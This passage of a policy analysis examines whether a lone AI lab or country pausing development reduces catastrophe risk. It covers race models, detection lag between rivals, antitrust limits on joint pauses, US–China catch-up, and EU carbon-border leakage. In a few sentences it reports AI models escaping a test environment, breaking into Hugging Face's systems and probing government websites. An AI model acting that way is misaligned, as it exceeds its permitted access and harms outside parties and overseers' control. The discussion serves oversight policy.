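Under a common rule, all the companies slow down together, so none falls behind the others. A month of delay costs them only what they lose by receiving their profits later, which Gan sets at r = 0.25 percent a month. The delay is worth accepting whenever V is at least r.

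A company that decides alone faces a different calculation. With N equally matched companies, delaying only its own work removes V/N of the hazard. It still bears the full cost of waiting, r, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize. Gan puts that second cost at κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much an early finish improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The company accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives:

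**V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

With three companies, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. A racing company will therefore delay by a month only if doing so reduces the hazard 33 times as much as would be needed to justify the delay under a common rule.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | First company finishes | Probability of catastrophe |
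|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | Month 18 | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule level | 0.06% at that company, 35% at the others | About month 20 | 57% |
| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | 7.7% | Month 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit | 0.06% | Month 69 | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction from a common rule, but hardly any of the delay. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that the two rivals finish about two months later than in a full race, compared with 51 months later under the common rule.

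Most of the risk reduction comes from removing the restrained company's own third of the hazard. Even if its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61 percent. That part of the benefit would disappear if only the first developer to finish posed a danger. The value of a lone pause therefore depends heavily on whether every developer adds to the danger or only the first to finish.

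The exact numbers deserve little weight. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that the three companies would spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability, so the model cannot show how fast real companies race. If the probability of catastrophe in a full race is 25 percent instead of 75, a month of delay must reduce the hazard only about seven times as much as under a common rule. The companies still go too fast in that case, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

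Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and does not limit speed. In the model, the accord leaves the incentive to race unchanged. Even if audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would respond by going faster, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. With the same share used for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent.

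### Whether a pause would change what others do

A lone pause could be worth much more if it persuaded others to stop. If A pauses for 12 months, it gains two months if nobody follows and 12 if everyone does. If the probability that everyone follows is p, the expected gain is 2 + 10p months. At p = 20 percent, that is four months, as much as A would gain by recruiting B. The case for pausing alone therefore depends mostly on p, and there is little evidence for estimating it.

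**Governments.** A leading company that gave up revenue to pause would show officials that it took the danger seriously. Supporters of past appeals gave up much less. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no company paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). That failure is weak evidence of how governments would react to an actual pause. But governments can also act without one. In the two months before the employees' statement, the US government had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks under export controls and delayed the full release of an OpenAI model, according to Nolan. A pause may add little to what officials already learn from dangerous capabilities and incidents. It would also have its full effect only once, so a company might do better to wait until governments are ready to respond.

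Rival AI companies have copied each other's safety measures when doing so barely slowed them down. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and made the same promise. But this access doesn't limit how fast either company works, so it is weak evidence that a rival would match a pause. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose, but when the prize is smaller, they speed up slightly in response to a small slowdown.

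Some researchers might prefer to work for a company that pauses. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he believed that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave OpenAI if it did not pause some of its work (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Researchers who mainly want to build more capable systems would have more reason to leave a company that pauses, and their move to a rival would be displacement. Nobody has published figures on which group is larger.

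In Gan's model, two companies race less hard than three. With two companies, each spends 11 percent of its computing power on capability, the race ends in about 28 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, the figures are 95 percent, less than 15 months and 81 percent.

The comparison between two and three companies overstates the benefit of a pause. A paused company keeps its chips and trained models and can return, so its rivals still have a reason to build up a lead. The model also assumes that changing the number of companies leaves total hazard the same if their research share stays the same. If each extra company instead adds its own fixed hazard, the remaining companies do not always slow down when one leaves. In Gan's examples, total risk still falls with fewer companies because there are fewer dangerous projects.

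### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026, but neither case shows clearly what a lone pause achieves.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work. It could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" danger level in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

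Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios described the two companies as publicly diverging and noted that neither was stopping. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

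The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents probed US government websites, and that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. OpenAI's largest run was still on hold when DeepSeek published a test version of its V4 Flash on 21 August, as Bloomberg reported. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google, a few days after news of OpenAI's second pause.

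These releases do not show that the pauses helped rivals. Companies plan and train such models well in advance, so DeepSeek and Google would probably have released theirs anyway. Nobody knows when OpenAI would have finished its next models without the interruptions, or whether it would have lost more time by ignoring the problem and suffering another security breach. Several AI companies had also reported security incidents that summer, so a rival that became more cautious may have been reacting to its own incidents rather than to OpenAI's pause.

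The August pause was also too small for a strong test. It lasted two weeks, much less than the median seven-week stay at the top of Epoch AI's index, and stopped only part of the work. A company can use idle chips for other projects. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, cites advice that developers should plan in advance which projects will fill the gap. If those projects also make AI more capable, part of the hazard moves to another team within the same company.

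Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable standard of safety. By that test, a pause that prevents an accident with the company's own model can succeed even if it is short and doesn't delay the industry as a whole.

### Why late sight of a rival's progress undermines restraint

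Even companies that would all prefer to go slowly may not trust each other to do so. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time. Each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger until the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment.

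Racing means going at top speed, and pacing means advancing no faster than safety research. α is the rate at which a company's profit grows as its own capability increases, and β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability increases. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous a race would be.

| Danger of a race | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
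| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing by both |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both paced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and gets only a brief period of safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, this leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival instead slows down once it catches up, the leader's slowdown can lead to lasting safety. A lone pause can succeed or fail at the same level of danger, depending on what the rival is expected to do.

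When danger is in the middle range, the threat of a future race can deter both companies from racing. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, and races permanently once it sees the other speed up. This works well if each can see the other's progress immediately, but in reality companies have internal models that outsiders have not seen. If a company can race in secret for a time L, it gains a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival can then start racing too, but cannot erase that lead.

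The following table uses Fudenberg and Koh's formula with the values above, a constant danger of 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety research, and a discount rate of 3. The time units are abstract. In one unit, a company at top speed multiplies its profit by about seven if its rival stands still.

| Time before the rival notices | Value of racing in secret, compared with pacing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% lower |
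| 0.3 | 5% lower |
| 0.61 | Equal |
| 1 | 3% higher |

When the lag in noticing cheating exceeds about 0.61, each company gains by cheating, so neither can rely on the other to go slowly. Only the lag changes from row to row, while the danger of a race stays the same. If that danger is above the upper limit in the earlier table, pacing can last whatever the lag. Below the lower limit, both companies prefer to race even when cheating is noticed promptly.

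Placing outside evaluators in each company could shorten the lag, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, provided that rivals learn what the evaluators see. The current lag can be long. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was a research system that OpenAI had never intended to release, and Nolan reports that it was more capable than the other model, which was newly released. Competitors watching only OpenAI's products could not have known how capable the research system was.

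### The antitrust obstacle to a joint pause

If companies cannot achieve much alone, they could agree to pause together, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including most agreements to limit output. A joint pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and Felstead warns that a court could treat it as an output limit.

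The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they understand the problem and meet agreed safety thresholds. The table lists four versions of the scheme and Felstead's assessment of the risk of each.

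| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers formally agree to pause together | High, because they jointly commit to limit supply |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a formal agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The law requires the pause | Largely gone, because the companies are obeying the law |

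In the first two versions, making a pause more effective also makes it legally riskier. A company that pauses voluntarily has no assurance that others will follow. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties would provide that assurance, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A safety justification might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. An engineering association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and damages three times the proven harm. State attorneys general could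 sue even if the federal government chose not to.

Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by issuing new guidance on when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect joint safety work. Gan suggests distinguishing limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Felstead opposes a general exemption because leading companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

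A law requiring the pause would solve more of the problem, because it would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The law's value would still depend on which developers it covered. If A, B and C are American companies and D is abroad, an American law could gain at most the ten months until D finishes.

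## What happens when one country slows its AI industry

A law can slow every AI developer in a country at once. That ends the race among domestic companies but leaves foreign ones free to continue. An American slowdown gains time depending on how far behind the main foreign rivals, Chinese companies, are and how fast they would advance with less American progress to learn from.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

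Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which is consistent with Epoch AI's average of seven months. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not benefit from following American ones so closely. It calls this drafting, after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another. Much of the public argument is about distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one, but drafting also includes copying efficiency methods that American companies have already proven, buying the same specialised training data more cheaply, reading published research and stealing secrets.

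America's AI lead over China looks longer when measured by computing power than by test scores. In a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that America has ten times China's computing power and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But a percentage gap can't be converted into months, because two systems that both answer nearly every question will score alike even if one is far more capable.

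If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap between them is wider than tests of public models show. The gap of six or seven months also reflects a period when Chinese companies could learn from American companies that were still advancing, so it doesn't show how long Chinese companies would need to catch up if American companies stopped.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

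In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a follower that advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion closes a share d of the remaining gap, G, each month. The follower's speed is therefore a + dG.

While the follower keeps pace with a moving leader, its lag in months is the gap divided by that speed, or G/(a + dG). This is the leader's lead. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks, diffusion slows with it, and the follower draws level after a longer time:

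**catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a)/d**

If the gap is 100 units, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time require *a* to be about 3.4 units a month and *d* to be about 13.3 percent a month.

| Months since the leader halted | Gap left | Gained by own research, per month | Gained by diffusion, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
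| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower takes twelve months to close the 100-unit gap, twice as long as it would at its initial speed of 16.7 units a month. Four fifths of that initial speed comes from diffusion, which slows as the follower runs out of things to copy. The follower closes 69 units in the first six months and the remaining 31 in the next six.

The follower catches up during the halt, but this isn't displacement, because it advances less than it would have if the leader had continued. Without the halt, each would have advanced 200 units in those 12 months. The halt removes all 200 of the leader's units and 100 of the follower's, so its leakage rate in this simple version of the model is −50 percent, assuming the follower doesn't respond by putting more effort into its own research.

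Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion, so Gan infers it from an assumed lead and catch-up time. If catching up takes 12 months, diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

ChinaTalk's figures suggest a shorter catch-up time. If we take them to mean that China's own research would need about 13.5 months to make the progress China now makes in 6.5, then diffusion supplies about half of China's progress, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about nine months. This inference is rough because ChinaTalk was estimating how far behind China would be, not how long it would take to catch a halted leader.

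Without diffusion, the extra time disappears. In Gan's full model, where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, a follower that is six months behind and keeps pace through its own research alone catches up in six months. If it also had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

### How much a leader can slow down

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it is fast enough. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/d. The follower never overtakes if v is at least a, but eventually does if v is below a, unless the leader finishes first.

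With the numbers above, the threshold is about a fifth of the leader's former speed.

| Leader's speed, compared with before | Where the gap settles | Catch-up time once it has settled |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 12 months |
| 50% | 37 | 6.8 months |
| 30% | 12 | 2.9 months |
| 10% | Follower overtakes after about 16 months | None |

If the leading country slows to half speed, it stays ahead but has much less time to halt later without losing its lead. If it discovered a serious danger after a long period at half speed, it could stop for less than seven months before the follower caught up.

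In Gan's full model, a leader that normally uses 50 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable could cut that share to as little as 0.86 percent and still stay ahead. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's normal speed. Because research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, the leader can match the follower's speed with less than 2 percent of the computing power it normally uses for research.

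Even this low threshold rules out the slowdown that was safest in Gan's model of three domestic companies alone. In that slowdown, a common rule had each company spend only 0.06 percent of its computing power on capability. When the model includes a foreign follower, it overtakes the domestic companies after about 13.6 months.

A stronger follower would raise the threshold sharply. If the follower kept pace without any diffusion, Gan's formula implies that the leader would have to spend about 25 percent of its computing power on capability to stay ahead.

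### What a slowdown by one country does to the risk

The race has the same start and finish as Gan's race between three companies. The follower also becomes a source of danger once its AI can automate machine learning engineering, and it gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

The results depend heavily on what happens after the first country finishes its programme. In Gan's main case, the danger from both programmes then ends, for example because the first country uses its new system to defend against the other country's. In the alternative case, each programme remains dangerous until it finishes. The table gives the probability of catastrophe in both cases, using finishing dates calculated from Gan's formula for progress.

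| What the leader does | Leader finishes | First arrival ends the danger | Both programmes run on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | Month 18 | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research computing to safety | Month 23 | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all computing to customers | Month 23 | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% on capability and 25% on safety | Month 33 | 41% | 86% |
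| Spends 2.5% on capability and the usual 5% on safety | Month 38 | 57% | 83% |
| Spends 0.85% on capability and the usual 5% on safety | Month 47 | 72% | 72% |

The 12-month pause delays the finish by only about five months, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the leader advances faster when it resumes. Most of the fall from 80 to 29 percent comes from safety research. With the extra computing power, the leader accumulates safety knowledge a little more than twice as fast as usual. By Gan's formulas, a year at that rate cuts the hazard of each later stage to about 11 percent of what it would have been.

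Time gained is therefore a poor guide to safety here. The slowest policy in the table gains 29 months, nearly six times as much as the pause, but leaves the risk at 72 percent. Most of that risk comes from the follower, which has much longer to build dangerous systems and catches up just as the leader finishes.

If the first arrival doesn't end the danger, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The leader makes its own programme safer, but the follower still goes through the same dangerous stages with much less safety knowledge. If the follower learned about safety at the leader's normal rate, the risk after the pause would be 62 percent. If it kept its own slower rate but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. A country that slows down alone may gain a lot by sharing its safety research, as long as the research doesn't also help others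 build more capable systems.

Some rules, such as a ceiling on monthly risk, make the leader safer but the world more dangerous. Under this ceiling, a developer slows down whenever its hazard would exceed a limit and moves the freed computing power to safety. This lowers the leader's probability of catastrophe, considered alone, from 75 to 65 percent, but with the follower racing, it raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent.

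At full speed, the leader crosses the second half of the capability range in only about three of the 18 months, but this stretch accounts for three quarters of its hazard. A ceiling slows the leader mainly in this stretch, so the follower can get close to it while both have very capable systems. At the closest point, the leader's catch-up time is 1.5 months. The probability that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13 to 47 percent.

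A rule that makes developers use older models for their research has a similar effect. It lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 68 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent. Spending less on capability from the start spreads the delay more evenly and avoids much of this problem.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. The model uses the same AI Futures Project scenario as Gan's model of three companies, and Gan assumed that the follower learns about safety more slowly. The follower also cannot change its plans when the leader slows down. If the race takes 36 months, the best lone pause lowers the risk from 87 to 49 percent, a smaller improvement than in the main case. The comparison between policies is more useful than the numbers, especially the finding that the same 12-month pause can help very little without safety research.

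### What limits on the follower would add

A country can make a rival take longer to catch up by slowing the rival's research, for instance with chip export controls, or by protecting its own secrets better so that they spread more slowly. Gan tests three such changes. In each case, the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk after the longest pause |
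|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Its own research is a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger. They also don't account for the measures' cost or feasibility. Halving diffusion would be hard because ideas spread through published papers, conversations and products.

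Whether it works better to slow the follower's research or to slow diffusion depends on the lead and the catch-up time. For small changes, the gain from slowing research is proportional to the lead, while the gain from slowing diffusion is proportional to the catch-up time minus the lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the two gains are equal, and a 10 percent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months to the lead.

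ChinaTalk's figures suggest a 6.5-month lead and a nine-month catch-up time. With those values, a 10 percent cut in China's own research would add about 0.7 months to the lead, compared with only 0.3 months for a 10 percent cut in diffusion. The case for favoring either secrecy or chip controls therefore depends partly on the share of China's progress that comes from diffusion, which nobody has measured.

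### Whether safety rules give up the lead

President Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks the United States must keep its lead over China. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he said "whoever wins AI wins". Abiri calls this kind of argument the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing down while keeping the lead. He worries that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety work. He proposes three steps: evaluators inside each company, common standards and speed limits in democratic countries, and coordination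 with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

The second step would be a slowdown by one side. According to Kumari, Amodei accepts that America's lead limits how far such a slowdown could go. He also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports, and calls for tighter controls on chips, smuggling and unauthorised distillation.

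Slowing down conflicts with maximising the lead. In Gan's scenario, using 5 percent of computing power for capability delays the finish by 15 months, which is within Amodei's range of one to two years, but the leader's catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months. Limits on diffusion and chips could restore part of the lead.

Much of the disagreement about cost comes from grouping very different rules together. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two of the laws Alexander considered, require the largest developers to publish safety plans, test for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. He put the direct cost of testing at perhaps $25 million, which is at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more it costs to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1 percent. He allowed another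 1 percent for rules that might follow, such as outside audits.

A 2 percent increase would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, that would shorten the lead by roughly three to six days. A 20 percent increase would shorten it by only one to two months. By the same arithmetic, selling China enough advanced chips to reduce the American advantage to twofold would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

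Alexander's cost figures come from informal conversations and guesses about future rules, but his conclusion about testing and disclosure would hold even if they were several times too low. The figures do not cover rules meant to slow development. Alexander thinks stronger rules could someday slow American AI substantially.

Amodei's proposals have moved towards such rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. In November, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. He still rejects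 a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Delaying the release of American models does not necessarily reduce the American lead over China. ChinaTalk notes that if American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from. If learning from American models is worth about six months to China, the real gap might hardly change, and could even grow. In Gan's terms, the delay slows diffusion but not American research. It would not protect anyone from an accident with a model inside the companies developing them, because capabilities would continue to grow there.

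Direct limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the lead. According to ChinaTalk, they would probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability requires several times as much computing power. A company that gives up a large share of its chips therefore loses a smaller share of its progress. Alexander adds that some safety rules could increase the lead. Better-protected data centres guard against both foreign spies and the escape of hostile AI, and tracking chips would help stop them from being smuggled.

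Abiri questions whether protecting the lead is worth abandoning safety rules. If rivals close a gap within months, the country gains only a brief advantage. This is a good argument for keeping rules that impose little burden. It gives less support to a long unilateral slowdown, because a lead that disappears quickly also leaves little time to slow down. A brief lead could still be decisive if AI soon crossed an important threshold.

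Abiri also argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this question, he notes, concerns environmental regulation. It shows that rules can encourage companies to develop better technology, but provides little evidence about rules meant to slow the technology itself.

The value of the lead also depends on what the leading country can do with it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not automatically bring military dominance, because manufacturing, energy and engineering talent matter too. Alexander thinks China is willing to stay one to two years behind in models if it can put AI to use faster in factories, robots and weapons. If so, rules that discourage schools,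 hospitals and small businesses from using AI could matter more to the competition than tests at a few large developers.

### How a slowdown can waste the lead

A country can use up its lead and gain little, as Gan's leader does when it pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers. It can also waste its lead by slowing down too early. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Safety research is most useful when the systems studied resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for the results to carry over.

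Waiting for such systems is also risky, because a government that slows development only near the end may let the follower draw close at the most dangerous stage, as under the risk ceiling. The best time to slow down therefore depends on how quickly safety research becomes useful and how fast the follower is advancing. Gan's model assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage, so it probably makes early pauses look better than they are.

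If companies keep building data centres during a pause, the unused computing power can let them advance much faster when the pause ends. A government that ends the pause suddenly, after an election or a foreign breakthrough, could face a more dangerous race than the one it interrupted. A failed pause may also use up the public support needed for a better one later.

### Developers who move abroad

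Chinese companies that continue their existing programmes are part of the industry that an American slowdown doesn't cover. Displacement would occur only if the slowdown caused American engineers, investors or customers to move to foreign developers, making those developers faster than they would otherwise have been.

Under the catch-up formula, if people and money leaving the United States increased the follower's own research by a quarter, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 10.7. If they doubled that research, it would fall to 8.2 months. A modest outflow would therefore shorten the catch-up time only slightly, but a large one could cancel at least most of the benefit of halving diffusion.

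A leading developer that moved its whole operation would be a more serious problem, because it would start at the frontier instead of six months behind. The slowdown would then delay it only by the time the move took. Engineers can move within months, while large data centres need chips, power and construction. But a developer can use chips in another country. NDTV reports that China can rent America's best chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia, which partly defeats American limits on selling them to China. This is evidence that computing work can shift across borders in response to a restriction, though it involves foreign customers and not American companies moving to avoid a safety law.

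Companies have threatened to leave. Abiri cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its AI rules were too strict. Such a threat is weak evidence of what a company would do, because the company can make it without following through, and it may persuade lawmakers to soften the rules. A company can also stop selling in a region without moving any of its research.

Abiri says that investment flows towards regulated markets. If that holds for advanced AI, ordinary safety rules are unlikely to drive developers out, but a strict speed limit still might, because it restricts them much more. Customers are also less likely to switch developers than the debate suggests. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue under a slowdown, but not all of it would go to Chinese developers.

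The rules that Alexander priced at 1 to 2 percent of training costs give a company little reason to move abroad. A strict limit on capability research would give it a much stronger reason, particularly if the limit applied only to work inside the United States and the company could still sell Americans the models it developed elsewhere.

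## Measures that keep a hazard from moving

A government that restricts a dangerous activity can also try to keep it from growing elsewhere. It can tax or ban imports produced by that activity, withhold something outsiders need, or apply its rules to what companies do abroad.

These measures differ in what they reduce. In the example at the start, covered actors cut their output from 40 units to 20, and outsiders raise theirs from 60 to 64. Stopping all displacement would lower the world total from 84 to 80. Cutting the outsiders' output by a tenth would lower it to about 78. Compensating covered actors for lost business might make the slowdown easier to bear, but would leave the total at 84.

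### How the EU charges for carbon at its border

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the carbon that foreign factories emitted to make their goods. It applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have owed the charge since 1 January 2026. They cannot buy the certificates to pay it until 1 February 2027 and must hand in the first ones by 30 September 2027, according to *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*, a summary by ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets.

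Each certificate stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide and costs as much as an EU emissions permit. Importers don't pay for every tonne, because European producers still get many permits free. Let E be the emissions from making a tonne of the product, b the benchmark, which reflects the most efficient tenth of European plants, and f the share of the benchmark that European producers still receive free. Then:

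**certificates per tonne of product = E − f × b**

The importer can also deduct any carbon price the producer paid in its own country. The free share f is 97.5 percent in 2026, falls to about half by 2030 and reaches zero in 2034 (S&P Global, *Europe's steel industry faces its 2026 reckoning with CBAM*, 2026).

If an importer has no verified figure for E, it must use a default value for the product and country. The EU adds 10 percent to most default values in 2026 and 30 percent from 2028, to give cleaner producers a reason to report their real emissions. The table shows the charge on a tonne of steel with emissions of 2.5 tonnes, a benchmark of 1.3 and the first-quarter 2026 price of €75.36. In this example, the default value before the mark-up is also 2.5.

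| Year and data used | Certificates | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, verified emissions | 1.23 | €93 |
| 2026, default value | 1.48 | €112 |
| 2034, verified emissions | 2.5 | €188 |
| 2034, default value | 3.25 | €245 |

A cleaner mill that emitted 1.5 tonnes would face a charge of only about €18 in 2026.

Companies that import less than 50 tonnes of iron, steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers a year are exempt from the EU's carbon border charge. This frees 90 percent of importers from the paperwork, but the charge still covers 99 percent of the emissions from these imports, according to the European Parliament's *CBAM*.

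### Why exports and fuel prices escape the charge

A German steelmaker that sells to Turkey pays for its carbon emissions, while many of its competitors there do not. Free permits used to reduce that cost on both exports and domestic sales. The EU is withdrawing those permits as it phases in the border charge, so exporters lose that protection and get nothing comparable. This is a serious gap if Misch and Wingender are right that leakage comes mainly from lost exports.

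The EU could refund carbon costs on exports, but Richter and Wanner think this would probably break World Trade Organization rules (*EU Climate Policy in a Globalized World*, 2025). The European Commission has instead proposed a temporary fund for exposed producers that invest in cutting their emissions, financed by a quarter of the revenue from the carbon border charge in 2028 and 2029. Germany's steel federation still calls the lack of a solution for exports a major shortcoming (SteelOrbis, *German steelmakers welcome CBAM extension but call for swift solution*).

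The charge also has no effect on leakage through fuel prices. In Richter and Wanner's model, if the EU cuts its emissions by a third, its chemical industry loses 2.4 percent of its world market share without the charge and 0.2 percent with it. But the charge reduces leakage only from just over 25 percent to about 18 percent.

### How importers can avoid paying

Importers can avoid the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) on steel by bringing it in as products that the rules don't cover. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 categories of such goods from 2028. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that this would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The agreement would also make online sellers outside the EU responsible for the charge from July 2028, to stop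 them avoiding it by splitting a large delivery into small parcels. Both institutions must still formally adopt it.

**Resource shuffling** is harder to prevent. Suppose a foreign company has a clean mill that supplies its home market and a dirty one that supplies Europe, each producing a million tonnes of steel. If the clean mill emits one tonne less carbon per tonne of steel, the company can save about €75 million in European charges by swapping the mills' customers. Both mills run as before, so world emissions don't change. The December agreement gives the Commission more power to trace goods and act on documented abuse, but a company that swaps customers may not have misreported anything.

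### First results

In *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade*, Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues (2026) matched shipments from Indian steel companies with estimates of their emissions. During the mechanism's reporting phase, which began in October 2023 and required no payments, high-emission companies significantly reduced their sales to the EU, while low-emission companies kept theirs steady.

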